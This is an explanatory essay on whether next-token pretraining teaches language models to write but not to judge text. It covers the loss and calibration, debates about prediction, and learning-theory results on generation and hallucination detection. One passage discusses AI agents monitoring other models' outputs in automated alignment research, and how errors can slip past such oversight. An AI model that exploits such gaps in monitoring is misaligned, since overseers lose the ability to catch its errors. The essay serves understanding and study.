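# Does next-token prediction teach language models to produce text but not to judge it?

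## What does next-token prediction train, and why might it leave judging out?

A language model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. To build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, developers first train a neural network to predict the continuation of an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and then turn the result into an assistant. The first stage clearly teaches a model to write, but it is less clear whether it also teaches the model to tell a correct answer from an incorrect one. One line of argument holds that it need not, because the training rewards likely continuations and never rewards a judgment.

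### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Engineers call the words and fragments tokens. In English most tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are split more often. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, gives the example of the German word "Trägheit" (inertia), which takes three tokens.

A language model outputs p(w | context), the probability of each token w given the text so far. After "So long and thanks for", the textbook's toy model, which has a four-word vocabulary, assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The network computes a raw score for each token, and the softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to one. A token can therefore gain probability only if others lose it.

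To generate text by sampling, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating until it draws an end marker. Pure sampling picks odd, rare tokens often enough to spoil the result, so developers usually adjust a setting called temperature, which divides the raw scores before softmax. In the toy example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, and 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

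A network can use the same conditional probabilities to write text or to score text written by anyone. Their product over all the tokens in a finished text is the probability the network assigns to the whole text.

### The loss, with an example

The first and largest training stage is pretraining. At each position in a real text, the model outputs its probabilities and the procedure compares them with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the cross-entropy loss:

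L = −Σ y(w) log p(w)

Here y(w) is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, the zeros wipe out every term but one, which leaves

L = −log p(observed token).

Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average next-token prediction loss over the corpus. At every step, the model receives the true preceding text, regardless of what it would have predicted. So in pretraining, the model never continues from its own output, and nobody grades that output.

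Suppose a web page contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.6. The loss is −ln 0.6, or 0.511. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the loss falls to 0.223.

Suppose the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.25 and "home" 0.05, where "home" could have begun a true continuation such as "home to the National Gallery". The slope of the loss with respect to a token's raw score is p(w) − y(w), which is −0.4 for "Canberra", +0.25 for "Sydney" and +0.05 for "home". Training moves each score against its slope, so the score for "Canberra" rises and the other two fall. The score for "Sydney" falls further only because it started with a higher probability. Both tokens lose probability because neither was the next token in the training text. The calculation doesn't label "Sydney" false or "home" true.

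*Sigmoid Head for Quality Estimation under Language Ambiguity* (Dinh and Niehues, 2026) describes the same effect in translation data. If one training pair translates a German sentence as "I will begin" and another translates it as "I will start", training on each pair penalizes the other's verb, and the model lowers its total loss by splitting the probability between two correct words.

Cross-entropy loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the corpus. Suppose that in some context the corpus continues with "Canberra" 80 per cent of the time and with "Sydney" 20 per cent, perhaps because people get Australia's capital wrong. A model that assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has an average loss of 0.500. A model that assigns 0.95 and 0.05 is closer to the truth about Australia, but its average loss is higher, at 0.640.

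### Calibration

Learning to match frequencies also pushes a model towards a modest form of calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70 per cent of the days for which the forecast was 70 per cent, and likewise for every other figure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows why pretraining has this effect. If a model gives too much or too little total probability to the texts whose individual probabilities exceed some threshold, then multiplying those probabilities by some common factor, and rescaling so that everything sums to one, would lower the loss. A model that has reached a minimum of the loss therefore has no such error.

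Tests on real models fit the derivation. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's plots of GPT-4's performance on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model's probabilities for A, B, C and D were a good match for how often those answers were correct, and the match was poorer after reinforcement learning.

A calibrated model can still make many errors, because calibration is a property of averages. A model that assigns 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.2 to "Sydney" can be perfectly calibrated, but it will still write "Sydney" one time in five, without any sign that the answer is doubtful.

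### What post-training adds

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text and does little else reliably. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and Jurafsky and Martin divide this process into three stages. Instruction tuning applies the same next-token loss to instructions paired with good responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses in which a person or another language model has chosen one and rejected the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses problems that have a clear right answer, such as mathematics puzzles.

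Rejected responses and failed puzzles provide a signal that a particular output was bad, which the pretraining loss lacks. But these post-training stages mostly reward the answer itself, so a model can receive the reward without ever judging an answer correctly. Developers can also reward the judgment. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate solutions did not improve its checking of them, while training it to check did improve its solutions. The argument about next-token prediction concerns pretraining, so it applies to a finished assistant only to the extent that post-training has not taught the model to judge.

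### What counts as judging

People use "evaluation" for at least four different things a model can do. The first is giving a verdict, such as whether the sentence about Sydney is correct. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a numerical version, which uses the probability that the model assigns to "Correct" as the first word of its reply. The second is choosing the best of several candidates, as Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, had each model do with answers it had generated itself. The third is writing a critique that explains what is wrong and how to fix it. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats critique models as a separate family from "judge" models, which compare pairs, rate from 1 to 5 or sort answers into right and wrong. The fourth is giving a likelihood score, the probability that the model assigns to a text, which can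 be used to rank texts without asking the model a question.

A language model generates verdicts, choices and critiques like any other text, by predicting the next token. Asking for a verdict means having the model continue a phrase such as "This answer is". Computing an answer's likelihood does not involve asking for a verdict, and the resulting score is a poor substitute for one. Long texts score low because each extra token multiplies the score by a number no greater than one. Jiang and colleagues warn that fluency can bias likelihood ranking, though they did not test it. Correct alternatives, such as "begin" and "start", also split probability between them.

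Dinh and Niehues measured the size of this effect. Across several models and language pairs, the correlation between the probability a model ordinarily gave its own translation and the translation's quality, as estimated by an automatic metric, was between 0.13 and 0.21. They then added an output layer that lets several tokens score highly at once, and trained it on the same kind of data without changing the rest of the network. The correlations rose to between 0.38 and 0.67. So the network held more information about quality than its original probabilities reflected. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (2026) takes a compatible view, based on formal language theory, that one model can both sample and score strings, but that deciding whether a string belongs to a language takes more than a probability.

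The argument below applies to verdicts, including choices between candidates, and to critiques so far as they contain a verdict. It can hardly apply to likelihood scores, because pretraining optimises them directly.

### The argument

Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. The pretraining loss rewards matching the corpus.
2. Matching the corpus is what production needs: a model that matches competent text will write competent text.
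3. No term in the loss rewards a correct verdict on a text.
4. Therefore a model's production can outrun its judgment.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states the third premise most plainly: pretraining data has no "true/false" labels attached to its statements, and the model sees only positive examples of fluent language. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West and colleagues (2023) write that the objective explicitly encourages reconstruction of the training distribution and encourages understanding only implicitly, where it helps with reconstruction. They offer this as one possible explanation for their hypothesis that models generate without the understanding a human would need for comparable work. Jiang and colleagues similarly suggest that autoregressive (left-to-right) pretraining resembles generation more than discrimination. They offer this as a partial explanation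 for results they already had, and neither group derives the gap between generating and judging from the training loss.

The second premise depends on what "matching" means, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives an exact definition. A distinguisher is a function that reads a document and outputs 0 or 1 as a guess at whether the continuation came from the training distribution or from the model. Model and corpus are ε-indistinguishable, for distinguishers up to a given size, if none of them has an advantage greater than ε in telling the two apart. A model that meets this standard with a small ε writes as well as the corpus, as far as any reader limited to tests of that size can tell, and it reproduces the corpus's mistakes at about the same rate. The standard covers only what the model writes, so it doesn't constrain the verdict the model would give on a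 bad essay unless essays followed by verdicts are common in the corpus. That exception is one of several points on which critics challenge the premises.

"Can outrun" in the fourth line can be read as a weak or a strong conclusion. The weak one is that pretraining does not guarantee judgment, because a low loss on the corpus doesn't determine how well the model will judge. This follows if the premises hold. The strong one is that the model will be worse at judging than at producing text. This doesn't follow, because failing to reward judgment does not penalize it. The loss has no term for arithmetic or botany either, yet Jurafsky and Martin use sentences about square roots and dahlias to illustrate how a model can learn both from predicting words. A model might learn judgment in the same way.

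The strong conclusion requires a further premise, roughly that an ability the loss rewards only in passing will lag behind one it rewards at every token. That is an empirical claim, and there are reasons to expect the reverse. *The Future of Facts* (2026) notes that verification usually comes down to a decision over a few tokens, such as True or False, whereas generation requires a whole sequence, and each step compounds the difficulty. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing valid text is in some sense harder than classifying it, because a generator must implicitly settle whether each candidate is valid. However, the classifier in their proof applies a threshold to the likelihood score, so the result doesn't directly concern verdicts.

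The difference between the weak and strong conclusions matters in practice because people already use models to check other models' work and plan to do so much more. Language models choose between responses in preference data and grade benchmark answers, where, as Kalai and colleagues note, they may mark a confident wrong answer as correct. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine a leading proposal for AI agents to take over a growing share of alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended. The agents' early tasks would include monitoring other models' outputs for misbehaviour. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that errors could pass unnoticed even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone, since much of the work lacks clear criteria and human judgment of it is systematically flawed. Anthropic has begun to try part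 of such a plan by testing whether Claude can find better ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one, as described in *Automated alignment researchers*.

If only the weak conclusion is true, the people running such schemes need to measure a model's judgment on each kind of work before they rely on it. If the strong conclusion is true, a model is a poor choice to check the work it does best, and they need another way to check that work, such as software tests, proof checkers, separately trained verifiers or people.

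## Does the training loss really never reward judging?

The pretraining loss does sometimes reward a correct verdict, because the web is full of people judging each other's work and the model has to predict their words along with everyone else's. The case against next-token prediction depends on the premise that no term in the loss does this, which is false if taken literally. The claim that pretraining trains a model well to write but not to judge also needs correcting, because the model writes nothing during ordinary pretraining.

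### Pretraining scores text that other people wrote

Predicting the next token is, in one respect, closer to judging text than to writing it. In the training objective, as given in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), every token comes from the corpus, and the model only scores each one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, takes the usual view that pretraining teaches a network "exactly one skill", predicting the next token, and that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards later "teaches judgment".

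The training text stays the same whatever score the model gives it. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls such training consequence-blind, and a commenter there gives a toy example. In the example's corpus, texts that open with one word always continue the same way, while texts that open with another continue in complicated ways. A program rewarded for writing predictable text would always choose the first opening. Pretraining doesn't reward a model for favouring that opening, because it evaluates the model on the openings in the corpus.

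There are exceptions. Corpora now include text that earlier models wrote, so the data is less independent of the model. *RLP* (2025) describes a variant of pretraining in which the model writes out reasoning before it predicts, and earns a reward when the reasoning improves the prediction. That reward still depends on how well the model predicts the actual continuation in the corpus, and plain next-token prediction remains the dominant method.

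Producing text comes later and needs no further training. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) points out that a token predictor is already a generator. Lowering its loss also tightens a limit on how well its samples can be told apart from the corpus. A model's average loss on whole texts equals the entropy of the corpus, which no model can reduce, plus D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the corpus's distribution and the model's. By Pinsker's inequality, no distinguisher has an advantage greater than √(D/2) in telling the model's samples from the corpus. If D is 0.02 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), the advantage is at most 0.1.

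For long texts the limit is loose, since D adds up over tokens. An excess of 0.02 nats on each of 1,000 tokens makes D equal to 20, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. A commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, summarises an argument by Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, about how long texts can go wrong. Each sampled token takes the model a little outside the human text it learned from. In a chess commentary, it may write that the queen was captured when it wasn't, a mistake not found in chess books, and then continue as though the capture had happened. Another commenter replied that people make such slips too, notice them and fix them. But fixing a slip requires recognising that a sentence already on the page is wrong, which is the ability in question.

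A program answers a question by sampling from p(answer | question), but to judge an answer on request it needs a different probability, p("correct" | question, answer, request to judge). Suppose a model gives "Canberra" 0.8 and "Sydney" 0.2 after "The capital of Australia is". If it is then shown the question, the answer "Sydney" and a request for a verdict, its probability for "incorrect" could be 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01 without contradicting the first two figures. A model that stored the predictions for each context in a separate row of a table could have one row right and the other wrong. A real network uses the same weights in both contexts, so what it learns about Canberra in one may well carry over to the other, but the loss rewards the carry-over only where the corpus has contexts that include a request to judge an answer.

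### Verdicts are text too

The training corpus contains many judgments, such as teachers' comments on exams, critics' book reviews, and forum users' replies that an answer doesn't work. When a reply reads "I checked, and your answer is wrong", the word "wrong" adds its own term to the loss, and training raises the probability of "wrong" in that context.

Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) made this point in general form in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2. They describe a task as p(output | input, task) and observe that a single sequence can hold all three, such as an instruction to translate, an English sentence and a French sentence. Supervised training would apply the same loss to the French part alone. A model with the lowest possible loss on the whole sequence would therefore also have the lowest possible loss on the translation.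 If the sequence instead held an exam question, a student's answer and a mark, the loss on the mark would be the one a developer would use to train an automatic marker.

GPT-2 gave some evidence that models pick up tasks this way. Its training pages happened to include translations, such as a news story that quotes a Canadian candidate in French and then explains the quotation in English. The model scored 55 on CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, matching or beating three of four baseline systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples. Judging answers is a different task, but the training text doesn't label either one, and a model would learn both the same way.

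Some human judgments shape a corpus without appearing in its text. To select pages for GPT-2, Radford and colleagues followed links that had earned at least three points from readers of the discussion site Reddit. The model was trained only on the pages that passed this filter, without their votes, which is close to learning from positive examples alone.

When the training text contains verdicts, the loss rewards predicting what the author said, just as it rewards reproducing the corpus's mistakes about Australia's capital. Suppose 70 per cent of forum replies to the correct solution of a counterintuitive puzzle call it wrong. Training would push a model that rightly assigns "correct" a probability of 0.95 towards assigning "wrong" a probability of 0.7.

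A professional examiner's marks are mostly right, so predicting those marks is nearly the same as judging the exam correctly. But a request for a verdict, without other context, doesn't specify whose verdict to give. West and colleagues say in *The Generative AI Paradox* that language models typically represent a medium with many authors, and tend towards what looks right for the whole distribution more than what would be right for one individual. They offer this as a possible reason for weak understanding in general. If it applies to verdicts, a model might blend those of the examiner, the fan and the crank. They add that context can bring a model closer to a particular individual, so a prompt that describes a careful examiner might get better verdicts than the question alone.

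A model can also lower its loss on verdict words without checking anything. If a reply begins "No, sorry, that's", those words already reveal the verdict. Base rates also help. If 90 per cent of the marked answers in a collection are right, a model that always gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.33, compared with 0.69 if it gives "correct" and "incorrect" equal probability. Checking the answers can reduce only the loss that remains after the model has used such cues.

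### How small the reward is

Training minimises the mean loss over all tokens, and verdicts are a tiny share of them. Suppose, for illustration, that one token in 10,000 is a verdict, and that the model's loss on verdicts falls by 0.5 nats, roughly the effect of raising the probability of the word the author used from 0.50 to 0.82. For anyone who wants a model to mark exams as examiners do, that is the difference between useless and fairly good. But it lowers the mean loss by only 0.5/10,000, or 0.00005. An improvement of 0.001 nats on each of the remaining tokens, perhaps from slightly better guesses about commas and common phrases, would lower the mean loss twenty times as much.

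Ward A, a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, illustrates the same point with the unfinished sentence "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". A person testing the model's knowledge cares about the next word, "Kenya", but the loss gives equal weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

Dilution makes learning slower and puts judging at a disadvantage when capacity is short. Radford and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that large models could learn several tasks from undivided sequences, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision. Their largest model also still underfitted its corpus, so there was competition for its capacity. But at the invented rate of one in 10,000, a corpus of a trillion tokens would still contain 100 million verdicts, nearly 800 times the number of training examples in CoQA. A small share of the loss also doesn't determine which ability comes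 first. *The Future of Facts* found that models consistently learned to verify facts before they learned to generate them.

The share of verdicts in the training text isn't fixed either. A reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* said that the case of a model trained only to predict human text was already "academic in 2024", since developers were adding synthetic data and other kinds of training. A developer who generates training text can include as many checked verdicts as the budget allows without changing the loss function.

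### Errors help to predict what comes next

The loss can reward detecting an error even when no one writes "correct" or "wrong". For example, a student might post an attempted proof that the sum of two odd numbers is even. The student writes both numbers as 2k + 1, adds them to get 4k + 2, and declares the proof finished. Someone replies, "You used the same k for both, so you have only shown that doubling an odd number gives an even one."

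After "You used the", a model that hasn't detected the flaw has to spread its probability over every complaint a reader might make. Suppose it gives "same" a probability of 0.02, for a loss of 3.91 nats. A model that has detected the flaw might give "same" a probability of 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. Its loss on that one token is 3.2 nats lower, and base rates alone can't produce this reduction because the model has to predict exactly what is wrong.

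A web page may show a computer program followed by the error message it produced when someone ran it. The best prediction of that message depends on the actual bug, whatever the programmer believed about the code, so here the loss rewards being right about the bug.

Most mistakes on the web, though, aren't corrected in the text that follows. A flawed proof usually continues to its conclusion, and an article with a wrong date keeps relying on it. The model then gets the lowest loss by predicting text that accepts the error. Detecting the error may still help a little, for instance in predicting the wrong total that results from a miscopied figure, but the loss doesn't reward the model for objecting.

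The architecture allows a network to learn to flag an error as it reads it, before any correction appears. Through a mechanism called attention, a language model at each position can use the internal results it computed at earlier positions. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training signals travel back along the same connections, so the loss on "same" can adjust how the network processes the second "2k + 1". In the essay's example of such early work, a network begins to retrieve the Eiffel Tower's location when it reads "The Eiffel Tower", although the next word is very probably "is".

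Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, tested how much of this early work models do only to help with later tokens. They compared ordinary training with a "myopic" version that stops the training signal from later tokens from reaching earlier positions. On constructed data they found clear evidence of "pre-caching", in which the network computes something that is irrelevant to the present token but useful for a later one. In language models the results pointed more to "breadcrumbs", in which the features that help with the present token happen to help with later ones too. Pre-caching increased with model size, so an early flag for errors is plausible in large models but doubtful in small ones. Training can reward finding the flaw even without an early flag, because the model can also look back over the proof when the reply begins.

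### Can prediction demand more than writing did?

Yudkowsky goes much further, arguing that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. He was responding to the belief that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The author of the line "8,633 = 89 × 97" picked two primes and multiplied them, but a model that has read only "8,633 =" has to factor the number to predict the rest. Yudkowsky grants that no such model will manage this for large primes. The example shows only that a predictor may need abilities that the author never used.

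In one of his more ordinary examples, scientists write a results section after seeing the results, while a model has to predict them. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* restates the argument more recently and borrows an example from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in which doctors keep notes on a disease that none of them understands. They record only that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later had a fever. A model needs something like a theory of the disease to reliably predict "fever" from the earlier notes.

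Yudkowsky says training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is different from imitating them. An actress who plays a careless person can guess which slips the character would make without being careless herself. If models work like the actress, predicting a student's faulty proof could require understanding both the correct proof and what the student misunderstood, in which case the loss would reward most of what a good examiner knows.

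Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, replied the next day. He agreed that the task has no ceiling at the human level, but objected that one can infer very little about what a real system will learn from what would minimise its loss. A network has limited capacity and uses it where prediction improves most, which he calls a problem of cognitive economy. Modelling random slips is not worth the capacity, since almost nothing predicts them. Systematic errors are often simplest to predict by emulating the process that produced them. A network could therefore predict the faulty proof by reproducing the student's confusion, without marking the step as a mistake.

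Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that a task's difficulty means much when a model is far from solving it. He imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's next move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games has done nothing impressive.

Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking to help it predict what a person would say, or does that thinking by predicting what a person would say. For example, a model might forecast a news story directly, or it might predict step by step how a person would reason about the story and reach a forecast that way. If the second forecast is better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. The same could be true of judging. A model might check a proof well by continuing the text as a careful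 reader would, and it would then be better at the kinds of checking that people write out than at those they do silently.

Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had claimed only that being an actual human is not enough to solve the model's task. A later defender argued that at roughly human ability, the loss still rewards further improvement. Kulveit accepted that broad claim but still disputed the step that compared the two tasks' difficulty. They agree on enough to refute "never", since prediction rewards detecting errors, even beyond the skill of the people who made them. But Kulveit's objection still applies to any inference from this to what a model has learned, and it is stronger because pages where only a real check improves the prediction are rare.

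### The argument restated

With these corrections the argument runs:

1. Pretraining rewards giving high probability to the tokens in the corpus.
2. Sampling draws on those probabilities directly, so better prediction carries over to production without another step.
3. A requested verdict depends on the probabilities in contexts where someone is judging. Such contexts are a small part of the corpus, and the loss there rewards agreement with the author. Detecting errors also improves the prediction of some later text, but most errors have no visible consequence.
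4. Therefore pretraining rewards judging indirectly, rarely and mostly toward the author's opinion, and a model's production can outrun its judgment.

The weak conclusion, that pretraining doesn't guarantee judgment, still follows from this version of the argument. The strong conclusion, that models will judge text worse than they produce it, now depends on how much a network learns from a reward that is small and sometimes favors bad judgment. We can't determine that from the formula for the loss.

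## Can a learner that sees only correct examples learn to recognise errors?

In some cases, a learner that sees only correct examples provably can't learn to recognise errors, even though the same examples are enough for it to produce new correct text forever. This result comes from a branch of learning theory about what any algorithm could learn from examples, regardless of its network or loss. It is the closest mathematical counterpart to the claim that training on text teaches production without judgment. But another theorem shows that if a model matches its training data and rarely writes errors, it already contains a good test for them.

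### Naming a language from its examples

In this theory a language is a set of strings, such as the set of grammatical English sentences or the set of true statements. Many of the standard examples use whole numbers instead of strings. In 1967 E. Mark Gold described a game in which an adversary chooses a language K from a numbered, possibly infinite list of candidates, which the learner also has. The adversary reveals the members of K one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example the learner guesses which candidate is K, and it wins if all its guesses are right from some point on. Nobody shows it a string outside K or tells it whether a guess was right.

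Gold proved that for many simple collections of languages, no learner can win this game. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) illustrate the problem with sets of integers in *Language Generation in the Limit*. Suppose the candidates include the set of all integers and, for every integer a, the set of integers from a upwards. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 upwards". If the learner never does, K is "0 upwards" and the learner loses. If it does, the adversary reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. If this never stops, the adversary reveals every integer, so K is the set of all integers and the learner has been wrong infinitely many times.

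The learner fails because no example conflicts with a candidate that is too large. If K is the set of integers from −1 upwards, every example also fits the set of all integers.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly when a learner can eventually settle on the right set from correct examples alone. Each candidate set L must have a "tell-tale", a finite set of its members that no smaller candidate within L fully contains. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can guess L, because the examples have ruled out those smaller candidates. The set of all integers has no tell-tale, because any finite set of integers has a smallest member a, and the candidate "a upwards" contains that entire finite set.

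A finite list of candidates always meets Angluin's condition, but even then the learner may have to wait indefinitely. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with two candidates: all strings, and only those of even length. The learner can guess "even length" until an odd-length string appears, and will eventually be right. But no number of even-length examples can rule out an odd-length one next.

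### Producing text without naming the language

Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the goal from naming K to generating new strings from it. Their learner outputs a string at each step, and it wins if, from some point on, every output belongs to K and is not among the examples so far. They proved that one algorithm wins for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning any collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list. That includes the collections of integers for which naming K is impossible.

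The integers also show how this can work. Suppose K is an arithmetic progression, a set of evenly spaced numbers that runs either upwards from a starting point or in both directions. The learner has seen 3 and 10. The spacing must divide 7, so 17, 24, 31 and so on belong to K whichever progression it is. The learner only needs numbers that all the remaining candidates share, so it can keep adding sevens for ever, skipping any numbers the adversary has revealed, without finding out whether K is, say, all the integers, the integers from −40 upwards or every seventh number from 3.

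In harder collections, the remaining candidates may share nothing except the examples themselves, so the general algorithm uses the order in which the candidates are listed. At each step, it looks for candidates that contain all the examples so far and lie inside every earlier candidate that also contains them. Kleinberg and Mullainathan call these candidates critical, and each one lies inside the critical candidate before it.

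K eventually becomes critical and stays so, because any earlier candidate that doesn't contain all of K drops out when the adversary reveals a string it lacks. From then on, every critical language further down the list is a subset of K. The algorithm generates from the last critical language it has reached, which is either K or a subset of it, so the strings it generates belong to K. It still can't check whether a given string belongs to K, because it can check strings against any candidate but never learns which candidate is K.

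However, the algorithm may produce a smaller and smaller share of the language. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026) report in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* that, for every countable collection of languages, a newer algorithm covers at least half of the target language K if it runs forever. Half is the best possible guarantee when the learner can't repeat the adversary's examples. So a learner can produce a large part of a language with only finitely many mistakes and still be unable to identify it.

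### Detecting errors

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, added a judge, called the detector, to the game. The adversary picks K as before, and also picks a set G, which represents everything a language model can output. The model hallucinates if G contains any string outside K. The detector receives examples of K one by one and can check whether a given string is in G or in any particular candidate for K. After each example it outputs 1 for "no hallucination" or 0 for "hallucination", and it wins if its answers are right from some point on.

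In their example, the candidates for K are the multiples of 1, of 2, of 3 and so on. Suppose K is the even numbers. A model that outputs the multiples of 4 makes no errors, while one that outputs the multiples of 3 makes errors such as 3 and 9. A detector can succeed by tracking the greatest common divisor of the examples. After seeing 12 and 20, it would guess that K is the multiples of 4 and wrongly flag a model that outputs the multiples of 6. If the next example is 14, the greatest common divisor falls to 2 and the detector stops flagging that model.

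A detector does exist for this collection, although Karbasi and colleagues mistakenly state that none does. The collection meets Angluin's condition because the number i is a tell-tale for the multiples of i, since any candidate that contains i contains all its multiples. The slip doesn't affect their theorem that a detector can win for a countable collection if and only if a learner could name the language in Gold's game.

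One half of the proof turns a learner that identifies K into a detector. At step t, the detector takes the learner's current guess and checks the first t strings in a fixed list of all strings. It reports a hallucination if any of them is in G but not in the guessed language. Once the guess is right and the search has reached the model's first real error, the answer never changes.

The other half turns a detector into a learner. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that lacks some member of K, leaving K and the candidates that contain all of K plus other strings. The learner runs the detector on each remaining candidate, treating the candidate as a model's output. The detector eventually flags the larger candidates as hallucinating, but not K. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that fits the examples and that the detector does not flag, and in the end that guess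 is K.

For arithmetic progressions, then, a learner can generate correctly after two examples, but no detector can learn to recognise errors from correct examples alone, however much memory and computing power it has. Suppose the model outputs every integer and the examples so far run from −1 upwards. The model's −2 is an error if K starts at −1 but correct if K is all the integers, and the examples fit both. The adversary can keep the detector changing its answer for ever.

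But the theorem concerns a single verdict on an infinite set of outputs. Judging one string is easy in this game. A detector can call the string an error until it appears among the examples. If the string belongs to K, it will eventually appear, and if it doesn't belong, the verdict was right from the start. This method is useless in practice because it rejects every correct sentence it hasn't yet seen, but it meets the definition of success. So the theorem doesn't show that judging individual answers is impossible. However, a guarantee "in the limit" doesn't ensure that the verdict at any given time is correct.

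### What labelled errors add

Karbasi and colleagues also proved that detection becomes possible for every countable collection once the detector sees labelled errors. In this version, the adversary lists every string, inside K or outside it, and labels each one correct or incorrect. The detector reports a hallucination as soon as a string labelled incorrect is in G. It therefore reports nothing if the model makes no errors, and if the model makes at least one, the detector reports a hallucination when that error eventually appears in the list, if not before.

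Karbasi and colleagues take this as theoretical support for reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's responses guide its training. The proof gives less support than they suggest, because its detector doesn't learn anything general from the labels. It relies on someone eventually labelling one of the model's actual errors, which the game guarantees. Human raters see a tiny share of what a model could write, so a practical detector has to generalise to errors that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many negative examples a detector needs and whether it could work if some labels were wrong.

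Even a signal much weaker than a label can help. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, studied a learner that sees pairs of strings and knows that exactly one string in each pair is correct, but not which. Two forum users who give opposite answers to a yes-or-no question provide a similar pair. When the data is uncorrupted, such pairs are harder to learn from than correct examples. If two candidates for the set of correct strings have no strings in common, a single correct example would tell them apart, but a stream of pairs with one string from each would always fit both.

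When the data contains mistakes, unlabelled pairs of one correct and one incorrect string can be more useful than supposedly correct examples. Suppose each candidate language contains every string except one, and the learner has to find the missing string. If the learner sees supposedly correct examples, one of which may be wrong, the adversary can list every string. Any of them could be the wrong example, so the learner can't tell which candidate is the true language, K. If the learner sees pairs instead, every genuine pair includes the missing string, because no other string is incorrect. The learner can count how many pairs leave out each string. If the number of false pairs is finite, this count stops growing for the missing string but not for any other, so the learner can identify K. The first half of Karbasi and colleagues' proof shows that a learner that can identify the language can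 also detect errors, so unlabelled pairs can be enough to make detection possible.

### A base model as a test of validity

Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech start from a finished base model and ask how its errors in writing relate to its errors in classifying. Their simplest result uses these quantities:

- V is a finite set of valid strings and E a finite set of plausible errors, and |V| and |E| are the numbers of strings in them.
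- p is the distribution of the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and p̂ is the distribution the base model has learned.
- err is the total probability that p̂ gives to E, or how often the model writes an error.
- The classifier calls a string x valid if p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, and an error otherwise.
- err_iiv is how often this classifier is wrong on a test in which half the strings come from p and half are errors drawn uniformly at random from E. The letters stand for "Is-It-Valid".
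- δ is a calibration error: the difference between the total probabilities that p̂ and p give to the strings above the threshold. Training with cross-entropy loss tends to make it small.

The result is

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The classifier can go wrong by accepting errors. The model gives each accepted error a probability above 1/|E|, so if the classifier accepts a tenth of all the errors, the model writes those errors at least a tenth of the time.

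It can also go wrong by rejecting valid strings. If a tenth of the training text falls below the threshold, a tenth of the model's own output does too, give or take δ. Valid strings below the threshold make up at most |V|/|E| of all the output, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest of that tenth must be errors. Errors above and below the threshold are different strings, so their shares of the output can be added. The factor of 2 appears because valid strings and errors each make up half the test.

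For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, leaving out 29 February, so |V|/|E| is 1/364, or 0.0027. If δ is 0 and the classifier is wrong on a quarter of the test, err is at least 0.5 − 0.0027, or 0.497. One such model puts all its probability on the right date for half of the people and spreads it evenly over all 365 dates for the others. The classifier rejects the right date for everyone in the second group, which is a quarter of the test, and the model generates a wrong date 49.9 per cent of the time.

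Kalai and colleagues use the result to explain why base models must make some errors. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can't tell whether a date is right if it has no evidence about it. They estimate that if 20 per cent of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model will get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

The same inequality also limits how bad the classifier can be:

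err_iiv ≤ ½ × (err + |V|/|E| + δ)

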